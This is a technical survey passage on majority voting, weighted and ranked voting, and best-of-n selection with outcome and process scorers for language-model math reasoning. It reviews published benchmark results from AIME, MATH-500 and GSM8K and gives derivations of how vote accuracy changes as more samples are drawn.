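*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, because scores on a single year's exam are noisier. Majority voting with 64 votes raised the accuracy of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 71.2% to 84.0%, and that of QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, from 60.0% to 68.4%.

*Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Loo, 2025) found much smaller gains when sampling Google's Gemini 2.5 models up to 20 times per problem on MATH-500. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 1.6 percentage points at 20 samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained 1.6 points, rising from 98% with one chain to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo concludes that large numbers of samples bring little benefit for the compute they use.

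Most of the disagreement comes from the benchmark. A model that scores 98% can gain at most two points, and Loo concedes that the problems may be too easy for these models. The experiment also differs from majority voting because a second model read the chains and picked the most consistent response instead of counting answers.

Komiyama and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they ran the same models on both kinds of benchmark. They collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open models and estimated how accurate voting would be with unlimited samples (the voting ceiling). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gained 15.6 points on AIME 2025 and 3.2 points on MATH-500, where it started at 92.8%. Across all 11 models, gains on AIME 2025 ranged from 4.2 to 23 points. On MATH-500, where they tested seven of the models, gains ranged from 0.3 to 6.6 points, and Phi-4-reasoning, which had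 the lowest starting score, gained the most.

The table compares these results. Its last column gives the share of the original errors that voting removed, calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | After voting | Votes | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 256 AIME and HMMT problems | 60.0% | 68.4% | 64 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 256 AIME and HMMT problems | 71.2% | 84.0% | 64 | 44% |
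| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% | limit | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 92.8% | 96.0% | limit | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 15 | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most when measured by errors removed, although that figure rests on eight problems at most. The small gains on MATH-500 therefore mainly reflect how few errors strong models still make on the benchmark, and do not show that voting has stopped working on them.

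Room to improve does not fully explain the gains, though. QwQ-32B had 40 points to gain and DeepSeek-R1 only 29, yet QwQ gained less. At least one of QwQ's 64 chains was correct on 85.2% of the problems, but on many of those its most common answer was wrong, which left a selection gap of almost 17 points.

The gains also varied by contest. DeepSeek-R1 gained 14.6 points on HMMT, where it started at 67.5%, but only six to seven on each AIME. QwQ gained eight to ten points on all three sets, although its starting scores ranged from 56.1% to 78.1%. On a single AIME, a three-point difference between two of these gains amounts to one problem.

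### How quickly the gain arrives

Toshniwal and colleagues also report the accuracy of voting with smaller pools, which gives a curve for each model on the same 256 problems:

| Votes | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 84.4% | 66.8% |
| 32 | 84.4% | 68.0% |
| 64 | 84.0% | 68.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained 11.6 points from the first eight votes and 1.2 from the next 56. QwQ gained 6.4 points from the first eight and 2 from the rest. One problem is worth 0.4 points here, so the apparent drop from 32 to 64 votes amounts to a single problem. In 2022, Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten samples because that captures most of the gain.

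Feng and colleagues explain this shape by working out how fast the vote settles on a single problem. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the model's most common answer and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. If the most common answer is the correct one, the chance that $x$ votes return something else is at most about

$$e^{-mx}, \qquad m = (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2$$

They call $m$ the margin. The error falls exponentially with the number of votes, and a larger margin makes it fall faster. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, the margin is 0.020, and the bound drops by a factor of ten with every 114 votes. With $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the lead is again 20 points, but the margin is 0.054 and the same drop takes only 43 votes. With $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, the lead is 10 points and the same drop takes 228 votes.

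The bound is loose when votes are few. For the 60–40 case, it allows an error of 60% at 25 votes, while the jury formula gives an exact error of 15.4%. The bound describes how fast the error falls better than how large it is. To test the predicted speed, the team took 100 samples per question from three open models on mathematics and multiple-choice tests, and fitted a decay rate to each question. The rates rose in line with the margin, with correlations between 0.86 and 1.00, and were about 20% to 50% faster than the bound requires.

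Lewkowycz and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder estimate, that picking the leading answer with 95% confidence can take up to $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ votes. By that estimate, their 64 votes were enough to separate answers whose probabilities differ by about 25 points, and a 10-point gap could take up to 400.

Across a whole benchmark, a few votes are enough for problems with large margins, so nearly all later improvement comes from problems with small margins. Coverage slows down for the same reason. When $p_1$ and $p_2$ are close, the margin is roughly proportional to the square of the lead. If small leads of every size are about equally common, the share of problems with a margin below $t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, and the average error falls as $1/\sqrt{x}$. Halving the remaining error then takes four times as many votes.

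Feng and colleagues proved this for several artificial families of problems and found much the same concentration of small margins in real models. On questions that a model eventually gets right, the measured error followed a power law very closely. Complete free-response sets also contain questions where voting converges on a wrong answer, but the power law still held there as the error approached its limit.

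A power law has no point at which improvement ends, and Komiyama and colleagues found gains well past ten votes. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was still rising between ten and 100 votes on all four of their benchmarks. On AIME 2025, five votes reached 85.4%, 11 points above a single sample, and more votes could add less than five points before accuracy reached its limit of 90.0%. That limit is estimated from the same pool of samples, so it is in effect the result of one vote among 80 or more chains. On a 30-question exam, 90.0% means 27 correct answers, and a near tie between answers to one question could move the limit by three points.

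### Weighted and ranked votes

A plain majority vote gives a careful solution and a careless one the same weight. It also discards every answer except the most common, and the correct answer is often among the next most common. For the 62-billion-parameter Minerva on MATH, the correct answer was the most common one on 43.4% of problems and among the five most common on 64.9%.

A weighted vote gives each chain a weight $w_i$, usually some estimate of how likely it is to be correct, and adds up the weights in place of the count:

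$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

In the counting problem from the first section, the wrong answer, 233, got four votes and the correct answer, 200, got three. If each chain ending in 233 had a weight of 0.4 and each chain ending in 200 had a weight of 0.7, the totals would be 1.6 and 2.1, and the system would return 200.

The obvious way to weight votes is by the probability the model assigned to each chain. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found no improvement over unweighted voting. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with a plain count, 74.1% with weights adjusted for the length of the chain, and 59.9% with unadjusted weights. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, so the adjusted weights were nearly equal.

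Later work found better ways to estimate confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each vote by a confidence score taken directly from the model. Across nine models and four datasets, weighted voting beat plain majority voting in nearly every combination, and it matched plain voting's accuracy with over 40% fewer chains on average.

The same study found that the best-calibrated confidence method helped the vote least. Calibration means that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and a score can achieve this just by recognizing hard problems. But weights improve the vote only if they separate right from wrong answers to the same problem. A score that gives 0.9 to every chain on an easy problem and 0.2 to every chain on a hard one may be well calibrated, but the weights within each problem are equal, so the result is the same as in an unweighted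 vote.

Some methods discard the least confident chains before voting. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) samples up to 512 chains and, in its strictest setting, keeps only the most confident tenth. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) samples 128 chains, scores each on its last 100 tokens, drops the lower half and takes a weighted vote among the rest. This scored 7.9 points higher than plain voting for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 and 7.8 points higher for DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2025. The figures are averages over 64 runs, which removes most of the sampling noise, but 7.9 points on a 30-problem exam is only two or three problems.

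Another approach, from *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), has each chain list several answers in order of preference and combines the lists with an election rule. One such rule, instant-runoff voting, eliminates the least popular answer and passes its votes to the next choice on each list. In the counting problem, the eighth chain ended in 234. If it had listed 200 second, a runoff would have turned the four-to-three defeat into a tie. Sakai and colleagues describe the gains from ranked voting as modest.

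*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared plain majority voting with several alternatives on MATH, AIME and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). The alternatives included keeping the highest-scoring solution and revising one solution in sequence. Plain voting did best, but the sequential methods needed so much compute that the study could run them only once, so those results are noisy. Sharma and Chopra found instead that refinement beat plain voting at equal token budgets. Their winning method also weighted its votes by how certain the model was, so some of its advantage may come from the weighting.

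Sakai and colleagues tried to measure how much a better way of counting votes can improve accuracy using only the samples. They drew 128 chains per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group that agrees internally keeps most of its weight, and a divided group passes most of its weight to groups with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test that covers many subjects besides mathematics, this scored 42.2%, against 40.7% for a plain vote among the 16 groups. Always choosing the right answer when any group had voted for it would have scored 44.7%, so the weighting closed a little over a third of the gap between the plain vote and that limit.

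## Why voting stops improving

Sampling more chains makes voting more likely to return the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On problems where the most common answer is wrong, more chains therefore reduce accuracy. Once there are enough chains to identify the most common answer on nearly every problem, adding more barely changes overall accuracy.

### Why the vote settles on the most common answer

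For a single problem, let $a$ be the answer the model gives most often, with probability $p_a$ per chain, and let $b$ be any other answer, with a smaller probability $p_b$. A running score goes up by one for each chain that ends in $a$, down by one for each that ends in $b$, and stays the same otherwise. Answer $a$ has more votes than $b$ exactly when the score is above zero.

Each chain raises the score by $p_a-p_b$ on average, so after $k$ chains the expected score is $k(p_a-p_b)$. The actual score differs from this by chance, but the typical deviation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, because the ups and downs of independent chains partly cancel. A pool 100 times as large has an expected lead 100 times as large and a typical deviation only ten times as large. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity lands far from its average, then gives

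$$\Pr(b \text{ ties or beats } a) \le \frac{p_a+p_b}{k\,(p_a-p_b)^2}$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Chains have a maximum length, so the model can produce only a finite number of different answers. Adding up the bounds for all of them limits the chance that any answer catches $a$, and this total shrinks to zero too. The vote therefore converges to $a$. (If two answers share first place exactly, each wins about half the time however many chains vote.)

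If $a$ is correct, accuracy on the problem tends to 100%, and if it is wrong, accuracy tends to zero. Averaging over the $M$ problems of a benchmark gives the voting ceiling:

$$\text{voting ceiling} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[a_i = c_i]$$

Here $a_i$ is the most common answer to problem $i$ and $c_i$ is the correct one. Bay and Yearick point out that the number of samples does not appear in the formula.

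In the counting problem from the first section, four of eight chains ended in 233, three in the correct answer, 200, and one in 234. Suppose those shares are the model's true probabilities. A single chain is then right 37.5% of the time, a vote among 100 chains about 9% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 chains about once in 100,000 tries. As the number of chains grows from 1 to 1,000, the chance that at least one of them reaches 200 rises from 37.5% to practically 100%. With 1,000 chains, two separate runs would almost always return the same wrong answer, so repeating the run would not reveal the error.

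### A benchmark that peaks at five votes

Suppose a benchmark's problems each have two possible answers. The model solves half of them (the easy ones) with probability 0.85 per chain and the other half (the hard ones) with probability 0.45. The jury formula from the previous section gives the accuracy of the vote on each half:

| Votes | Easy half (p = 0.85) | Hard half (p = 0.45) | Whole benchmark |
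|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 42.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| 25 | 100% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 101 | 100% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Voting over 25 chains is barely more accurate than using one, and voting over 101 is clearly worse. But coverage, the share of problems on which at least one chain is correct, is 97.5% at five samples and 99.9% at 11.

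The reason for the peak is easiest to see by adding votes two at a time. If $k$ is odd, two more votes can change the result only when a single chain decides the current vote. If the correct answer is one vote behind, two more correct chains put it in front. If it is one vote ahead, two wrong chains put it behind. Combining these cases gives the change in accuracy on a problem with success rate $p$:

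$$P_{k+2}-P_k = \binom{k}{(k+1)/2}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{(k+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

The factor $2p-1$ makes the change positive on easy problems and negative on hard ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ controls how quickly the changes shrink. It is 0.1275 for the easy problems and 0.2475 for the hard ones, so the gains shrink much faster than the losses. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy half and lowers it by 2.5 on the hard half. Going from five to seven raises it by 1.45 points on the easy half and lowers it by 1.52 on the hard half, so that step and every later one lower the average.

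Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out where this kind of curve peaks. If a share $\alpha$ of the problems is easy with success rate $p_E$ and the rest are hard with success rate $p_H$, the best number of votes is about

$$k^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_E-1}{1-2p_H}\right)}{\ln\dfrac{p_H(1-p_H)}{p_E(1-p_E)}}$$

For the benchmark above this is 5.9, which rounds to six. With random tie-breaking, six votes are exactly as accurate as five, so the formula agrees with the table. The curve rises and then falls when $p_E+p_H$ is above 1 and there are enough easy problems for the first step to be a gain, which here means more than 22% of the benchmark. (The theorem in the paper has the inequality for the share of easy problems the wrong way round, but the paper's own simulations match this version.)

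Chen and colleagues also observed the effect in a real model, GPT-3.5. They collected 400 answers to each question in four multiple-choice tests and simulated votes of different sizes from that pool. On high-school physics questions and on a set of fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. On one fact-checking question, 34% of the answers were correct and 56% gave the same wrong option, so a large vote was certain to fail. The model is old, and multiple-choice results carry over poorly to open-answer mathematics.

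Curves can also dip before they rise, or hardly move for a long time. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, constructs two-answer benchmarks that all start at 75% accuracy. Three of them, with accuracies from the jury formula, are:

| Mix of problems | 1 vote | 5 votes | 101 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at p = 0.9, 30% at p = 0.4 | 75.0% | 78.9% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
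| 58% at p = 1, 21% at p = 0.6, 21% at p = 0.2 | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| 49% at p = 1, 51% at p = 0.51 | 75.0% | 75.4% | 78.6% | 100% |

The last two benchmarks are almost level at 101 votes, but one has nearly reached its ceiling and the other is more than 20 points below its own. Liu proves that accuracy at any finite set of vote counts cannot determine the limit without an assumption about how many problems lie close to $p = 0.5$. A measured curve that looks flat is therefore good evidence that the next few doublings of the pool will add little accuracy, but weaker evidence of where the ceiling is.

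### What changes when wrong answers differ

On a problem with many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most chains are wrong. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the condition with two quantities: the success rate $p$, and the share $\kappa$ of the wrong chains that give the most popular wrong answer. The correct answer's lead over its strongest rival, as a share of all chains, is

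$$\Delta = p-\kappa(1-p)$$

More votes help if $\Delta$ is positive and hurt if it is negative. The break-even success rate is $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. If all the wrong chains agree, the model must be right more than half the time, as in the two-answer case. If half of them agree, it must be right more than a third of the time, and if a fifth agree, more than a sixth of the time. In the counting problem, four of the five wrong chains agreed, so the break-even rate was 44% and the model's 37.5% success rate was too low.

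Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. So on more than half of the problems that a large vote gets right, a typical chain is wrong.

Bay and Yearick also suggest a rule for when to stop sampling, based on the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$. This equals the number of different answers if all are equally common, and is smaller if a few dominate. The median for this model was about 13 per problem, and they recommend roughly that order of votes. The rule works for typical problems but fails on close ones. A problem with two answers at 51% and 49% has an effective number of about two, yet a vote needs nearly 7,000 chains to return the leading answer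 95% of the time. The margin between the top two answers, which Feng and colleagues used, is a better guide.

### The gap between coverage and the vote

Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 27% with one sample. Voting raised it to 45% at about 64 samples, where it stayed up to 256 samples while coverage climbed to 88%, leaving a selection gap of 43 points. On GSM8K, Bay and Yearick found that voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 77% with one sample to 87%, while coverage reached 100% at 10,000 samples. Voting raised the 70B model's accuracy from 93% to 97%. Bay and Yearick could not compute a vote for either model on MATH because their program for extracting answers handled only plain numbers.

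Neither vote curve for the small Llama models falls noticeably after it levels off. On open-answer mathematics, extra votes hurt on some problems but still help on close ones, and the two effects seem to roughly balance. Any declines tend to be tiny. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) compared votes of 24 and 56 chains on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. With 56 chains, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 91.8%, while Qwen3-4B solved two fewer problems and Phi-4 five fewer. The main drawback of sampling too many chains in mathematics is wasted compute.

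A vote can fail because a wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one, or because no chain reached the correct answer. A better selection method could help only in the first case. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often each kind of failure happens with three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. They used 150 questions, 30 from each of five competitions held in 2025 and 2026, and took votes among 16 chains.

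On average, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the pool of sampled answers contained a correct one in 87.7%. A correct answer was therefore present but lost the vote in about 9% of cases, and was absent in about 12%. Only 43% of the wrong votes had a correct answer in the pool (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

The next table puts these results beside the earlier ones. Its last column divides the selection gap by the share of votes that were wrong.

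| Model and benchmark | Samples | Vote | Coverage | Selection gap | Wrong votes with a correct answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 87% | 100% | 13 points | about 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 88% | 43 points | 78% |
| QwQ-32B, 256 AIME and HMMT problems | 64 | 68.4% | 85.2% | 17 points | 53% |
| Three reasoning models, 150 contest problems | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 9 points | 43% |

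The share in the last column rises with pool size because larger pools contain more rare answers. With 16 chains, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of producing no correct chain. So "absent" here means absent from a pool of that size, and a larger pool would turn some absent answers into outvoted ones. This would improve voting accuracy very little, because answers that rare seldom win.

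### Whether reasoning makes models repeat the same mistake

Voting relies on wrong answers being scattered, so it would work less well on reasoning models if their errors clustered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests this by comparing two sizes of Qwen3 with and without a reasoning chain on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

The study measures clustering by the chance that two wrong chains, picked at random from the same problem, give the same answer. If a problem has $n$ wrong chains and $n_b$ of them end in answer $b$, this is

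$$C = \sum_b \frac{n_b(n_b-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The counting problem had five wrong chains, four of which ended in 233, so $C$ is $(4\times3)/(5\times4)$, or 0.6. Averages over the problems with at least two wrong chains were:

| Benchmark | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
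| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The figure was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. This could be because models make fewer errors when they reason, so the two averages cover different problems, and the problems they still get wrong may be those with a tempting mistake. To check this, the study kept only problems where both settings produced at least two errors. The figure was still higher with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough such problems, by a median of 0.12.

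Voting removed at least as large a share of errors for reasoning models as for other models. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others. The study first appeared to find a threefold advantage for non-reasoning models because they had more errors to remove.

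The likely explanation is that reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which most chains are wrong. Such problems averaged 36.9% of the total without reasoning and 13.6% with it. On these problems, voting still found the correct answer 14.4% of the time for non-reasoning models and 9.8% of the time for reasoning models. Clustering predicts a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.10$) because reasoning models have so few such problems.

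This experiment isolates the effect of writing a reasoning chain, since both settings share the same training. Evidence on reasoning training itself is weaker. On questions where a 20-sample vote had failed, Shen and Yao found that the wrong chains agreed more in larger models and in models built for reasoning. On many of those questions, every wrong chain gave the same answer. Both of their tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice, and the models differ in more than reasoning training.

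If reasoning raises both the success rate $p$ and the clustering $\kappa$, the lead $\Delta$ can move either way. Suppose it lifts $p$ from 0.3 to 0.4 on some problem and $\kappa$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The lead then rises from 0.02 to 0.04, and voting still converges to the correct answer. If $\kappa$ rose to 0.7 instead, the lead would be −0.02 and extra votes would start to lower accuracy, even though each chain is more accurate than before.

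### Why wrong majorities are hard to overturn

A method could improve on voting by recovering the nine cases in 100 where a correct answer loses, but it would have to distinguish them from the many more cases where the majority is right and a few chains give other answers. Cai and colleagues counted both kinds for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, using 24 chains per problem. In 36 cases, the vote was wrong and the runner-up was correct. In 680 cases, the vote was right but at least one chain gave a different answer. A check that found half of the 36 and wrongly overturned only 5% of the 680 would fix 18 answers and break 34.

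Several methods lowered accuracy. Having the model review its own solutions reduced it from 94.7% to 93.1%. Drawing extra attempts for the 593 most ambiguous questions and adding them to the vote reduced it from 94.8% to 94.2%. In another test, the model solved the problem again after receiving one interpretation of it as a hypothesis. Replacing the vote with those new answers corrected six errors but introduced 176, which reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 81.7%.

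Weighting votes by confidence is a less drastic way to overturn a majority, but the study that ran Qwen3 with and without reasoning found no reliable gain from it either. It tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for multiple tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. These results conflict with the gains from weighting described in the previous section. With eight chains per problem, the study could have missed a small improvement, but its results make a large one unlikely for the confidence measures it tested.

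ARBITER, the method that Cai and colleagues settled on, keeps the majority answer unless other evidence outweighs it. The model first answers each problem 24 times in the ordinary way. It then answers another 24 times after writing down what the problem is asking, and about four more times with one of the competing interpretations as a hypothesis. Let $b$, $f$ and $g$ be the vote counts from these three batches, with subscript 1 for the majority answer and 2 for the runner-up. The score is

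$$\Delta_2 = \ln\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f\ln\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g\ln\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

The weights $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of each extra batch that ended in one of the two leading answers, so a batch with scattered answers counts for less. The system returns the runner-up only if the score is positive. In the paper's worked example, the runner-up lost the ordinary vote 18 to 4 but won the two extra batches 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. With both weights at 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61, which add up to 0.72, so the system returns the runner-up. The last batch contributes the most although it has only four chains, because the formula uses ratios. Cai and colleagues chose ratios over totals so that a large batch of correlated answers from one model could not outweigh the original vote.

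They tested the rule with three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of multiple-choice high-school mathematics questions, for a total of 6,267 cases. It changed 168 answers: 78 went from wrong to right, 35 went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. The net gain of 43 correct answers raised overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The runner-up was correct in 273 cases where the vote was wrong, so the rule achieved about 16% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between the top two answers.

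The best result was for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, which rose from 51.6% to 54.6%, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing there. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain for Llama on the multiple-choice set, from about 78% to about 82%, but the fixed rule reached 80.0% on that set. The method also uses more than twice as many chains as the vote it improves on. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed flat with 56 ordinary chains, which suggests that extra votes would not have done as well as the method, but Cai and colleagues did not run that comparison on the other two benchmarks.

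### Extra reasoning and executed programs

In 12 cases in 100, the pool contains no correct answer, so a method that chooses among existing answers cannot help. Ma and Zhang therefore tested ways of producing new answers. They started from the 16-chain vote, collected eight more answers, and overrode the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. They tried minimums of five, six, seven and eight. They counted *rescues*, where an override replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, and *regressions*, where it did the reverse. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions in $N$ cases, accuracy changes by $(R-D)/N$.

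In one version, the eight extra answers were more reasoning chains from the same model. Requiring five of the eight to agree before overriding the original vote changed 1% of the votes and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Requiring six raised accuracy by 0.15 points, and requiring seven or eight produced no overrides. When the original vote was wrong, the extra chains usually split among several answers (60% of cases) or confirmed the wrong answer (31%), as expected if voting converges to the model's most common answer. If the model reaches the correct answer 30% of the time, five or more chains out of eight will agree on it only about 6% of the time.

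In another version, Ma and Zhang asked the model to write eight Python programs that compute the answer, for example by exhaustive search or exact arithmetic. They ran each program for up to a minute and discarded any that printed a number without computing it.

| Programs that must agree | Rescues per 100 cases | Regressions per 100 cases | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 2.15 points |
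| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 points |
| 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 points |

When six of eight programs must agree to override the vote, the gain has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 4.4 points. The gain is modest next to the 21.6% of votes that were wrong, but it takes only eight extra attempts, and no correct answer in this sample became wrong. A stricter threshold mainly corrects fewer wrong votes. When all eight programs had to agree, the overrides came from eight distinct questions, and two thirds of the wrong votes had too few usable programs to reach the threshold.

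Programs may help because they reach the answer by a different route, or because the computer does the arithmetic without mistakes. Ma and Zhang tested the second possibility in a side experiment on gpt-oss-20b, using an earlier set of questions and a looser agreement rule. They compared running the programs with asking the model to predict what the same programs would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 6.5), while the predicted outputs never overrode a vote. This suggests the gain came from execution, although all 15 overrides came from only five questions.

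## Scoring each solution and keeping the best

Instead of counting final answers, a system can have a second model, called a scorer, read each solution and estimate how likely it is to be correct. The system then returns the solution with the highest score. This is best-of-n:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} s(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the sampled solutions and $s$ is the score. In the counting problem from the first section, four chains answered 233 and three gave the correct answer, 200, so the vote returned 233. Best-of-n returns 200 if any one of those three chains gets the top score. With a good enough scorer, one correct chain in a thousand is enough, so coverage limits best-of-n and the voting ceiling does not apply. But a single wrong chain makes the final answer wrong if it outscores every correct one.

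### Learning from final answers

An outcome scorer learns from solutions that carry a single label, right or wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, built one in three steps:

1. They trained a GPT-3 model briefly on the 7,500 training problems, to serve as the generator.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each one by checking its final answer.
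3. They trained a second model on these 750,000 or so labelled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

The labels cost nothing beyond the answer key, but they mark lucky answers as correct.

At test time the team sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a scorer of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so adding the scorer improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The scorer did not help when there were few training problems. A large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. The team suspected that the scorer often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work.

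Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They used 100 samples for most experiments because that captured most of the gain.

### Grading every step

A process scorer learns from a label on each step. Unlike an outcome label, these labels show where a solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. The labellers stopped at the first incorrect step. The team mostly showed them solutions with a wrong answer and a high score from the current scorer, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each.

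The trained scorer gives each step a probability $s_j$ of being correct. The score for the whole solution is the probability that every step is correct, which the team computed as a product:

$$S = \prod_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

Suppose the steps of a four-step solution to the counting problem score 0.98, 0.97, 0.15 and 0.95, with the low score on the step that subtracts 33 only once. The product of these scores is 0.14, while a correct solution with 0.95 on all four steps gets 0.81. Multiplying also lowers the scores of longer solutions, since 20 steps at 0.98 each give 0.67.

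Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions from a GPT-4 model for each of 500 MATH test problems and compared three ways of choosing:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Outcome scorer | 72.4% |
| Process scorer | 78.2% |

The process scorer led at every pool size, and its lead grew with the pool.

The outcome scorer's training set was about ten times as large as the process scorer's, which leaned heavily towards wrong answers. For a fairer comparison, the team trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large process scorer to label them. Step labels still gave better results at every amount of training data. Whole-solution labels from the large scorer also worked better than labels from the answer key, probably because the large scorer could reject correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

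The process scorer's advantage also held on new material. On 234 questions from recent US school exams and contests, with 100 samples each, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome scorer and 61.3% for voting. The outcome scorer did worse than voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics questions, so its overall lead over voting came from the mathematics contests.

The most striking published result for a scorer came with the first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME:

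| Method | Accuracy | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 74% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote over 64 samples | 83% | 12.5 |
| Highest of 1,000 samples by a learned scoring function | 93% | 13.9 |

The post does not describe the scoring function or report results for a vote over 1,000 samples or a re-ranking of 64. The last ten points amount to about three of the year's 30 problems, and most of that gain probably came from the scorer, because voting gains little beyond 64 samples on most problems.

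### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so most later process scorers use automatic ones. The usual method, introduced with Math-Shepherd, cuts a solution off after a step and has a model finish it several times. If the continuations reach the correct answer, the step gets a good label. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean instead, and lists human annotators and sampled continuations as the main sources in earlier work.

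Labels from continuations are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared scorers trained on three kinds of labels. They measured how well each scorer found the first wrong step in a solution (an F1 score, where 100 is perfect) and how accurately it chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

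| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first wrong step | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of another model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Majority voting on the same solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all three.

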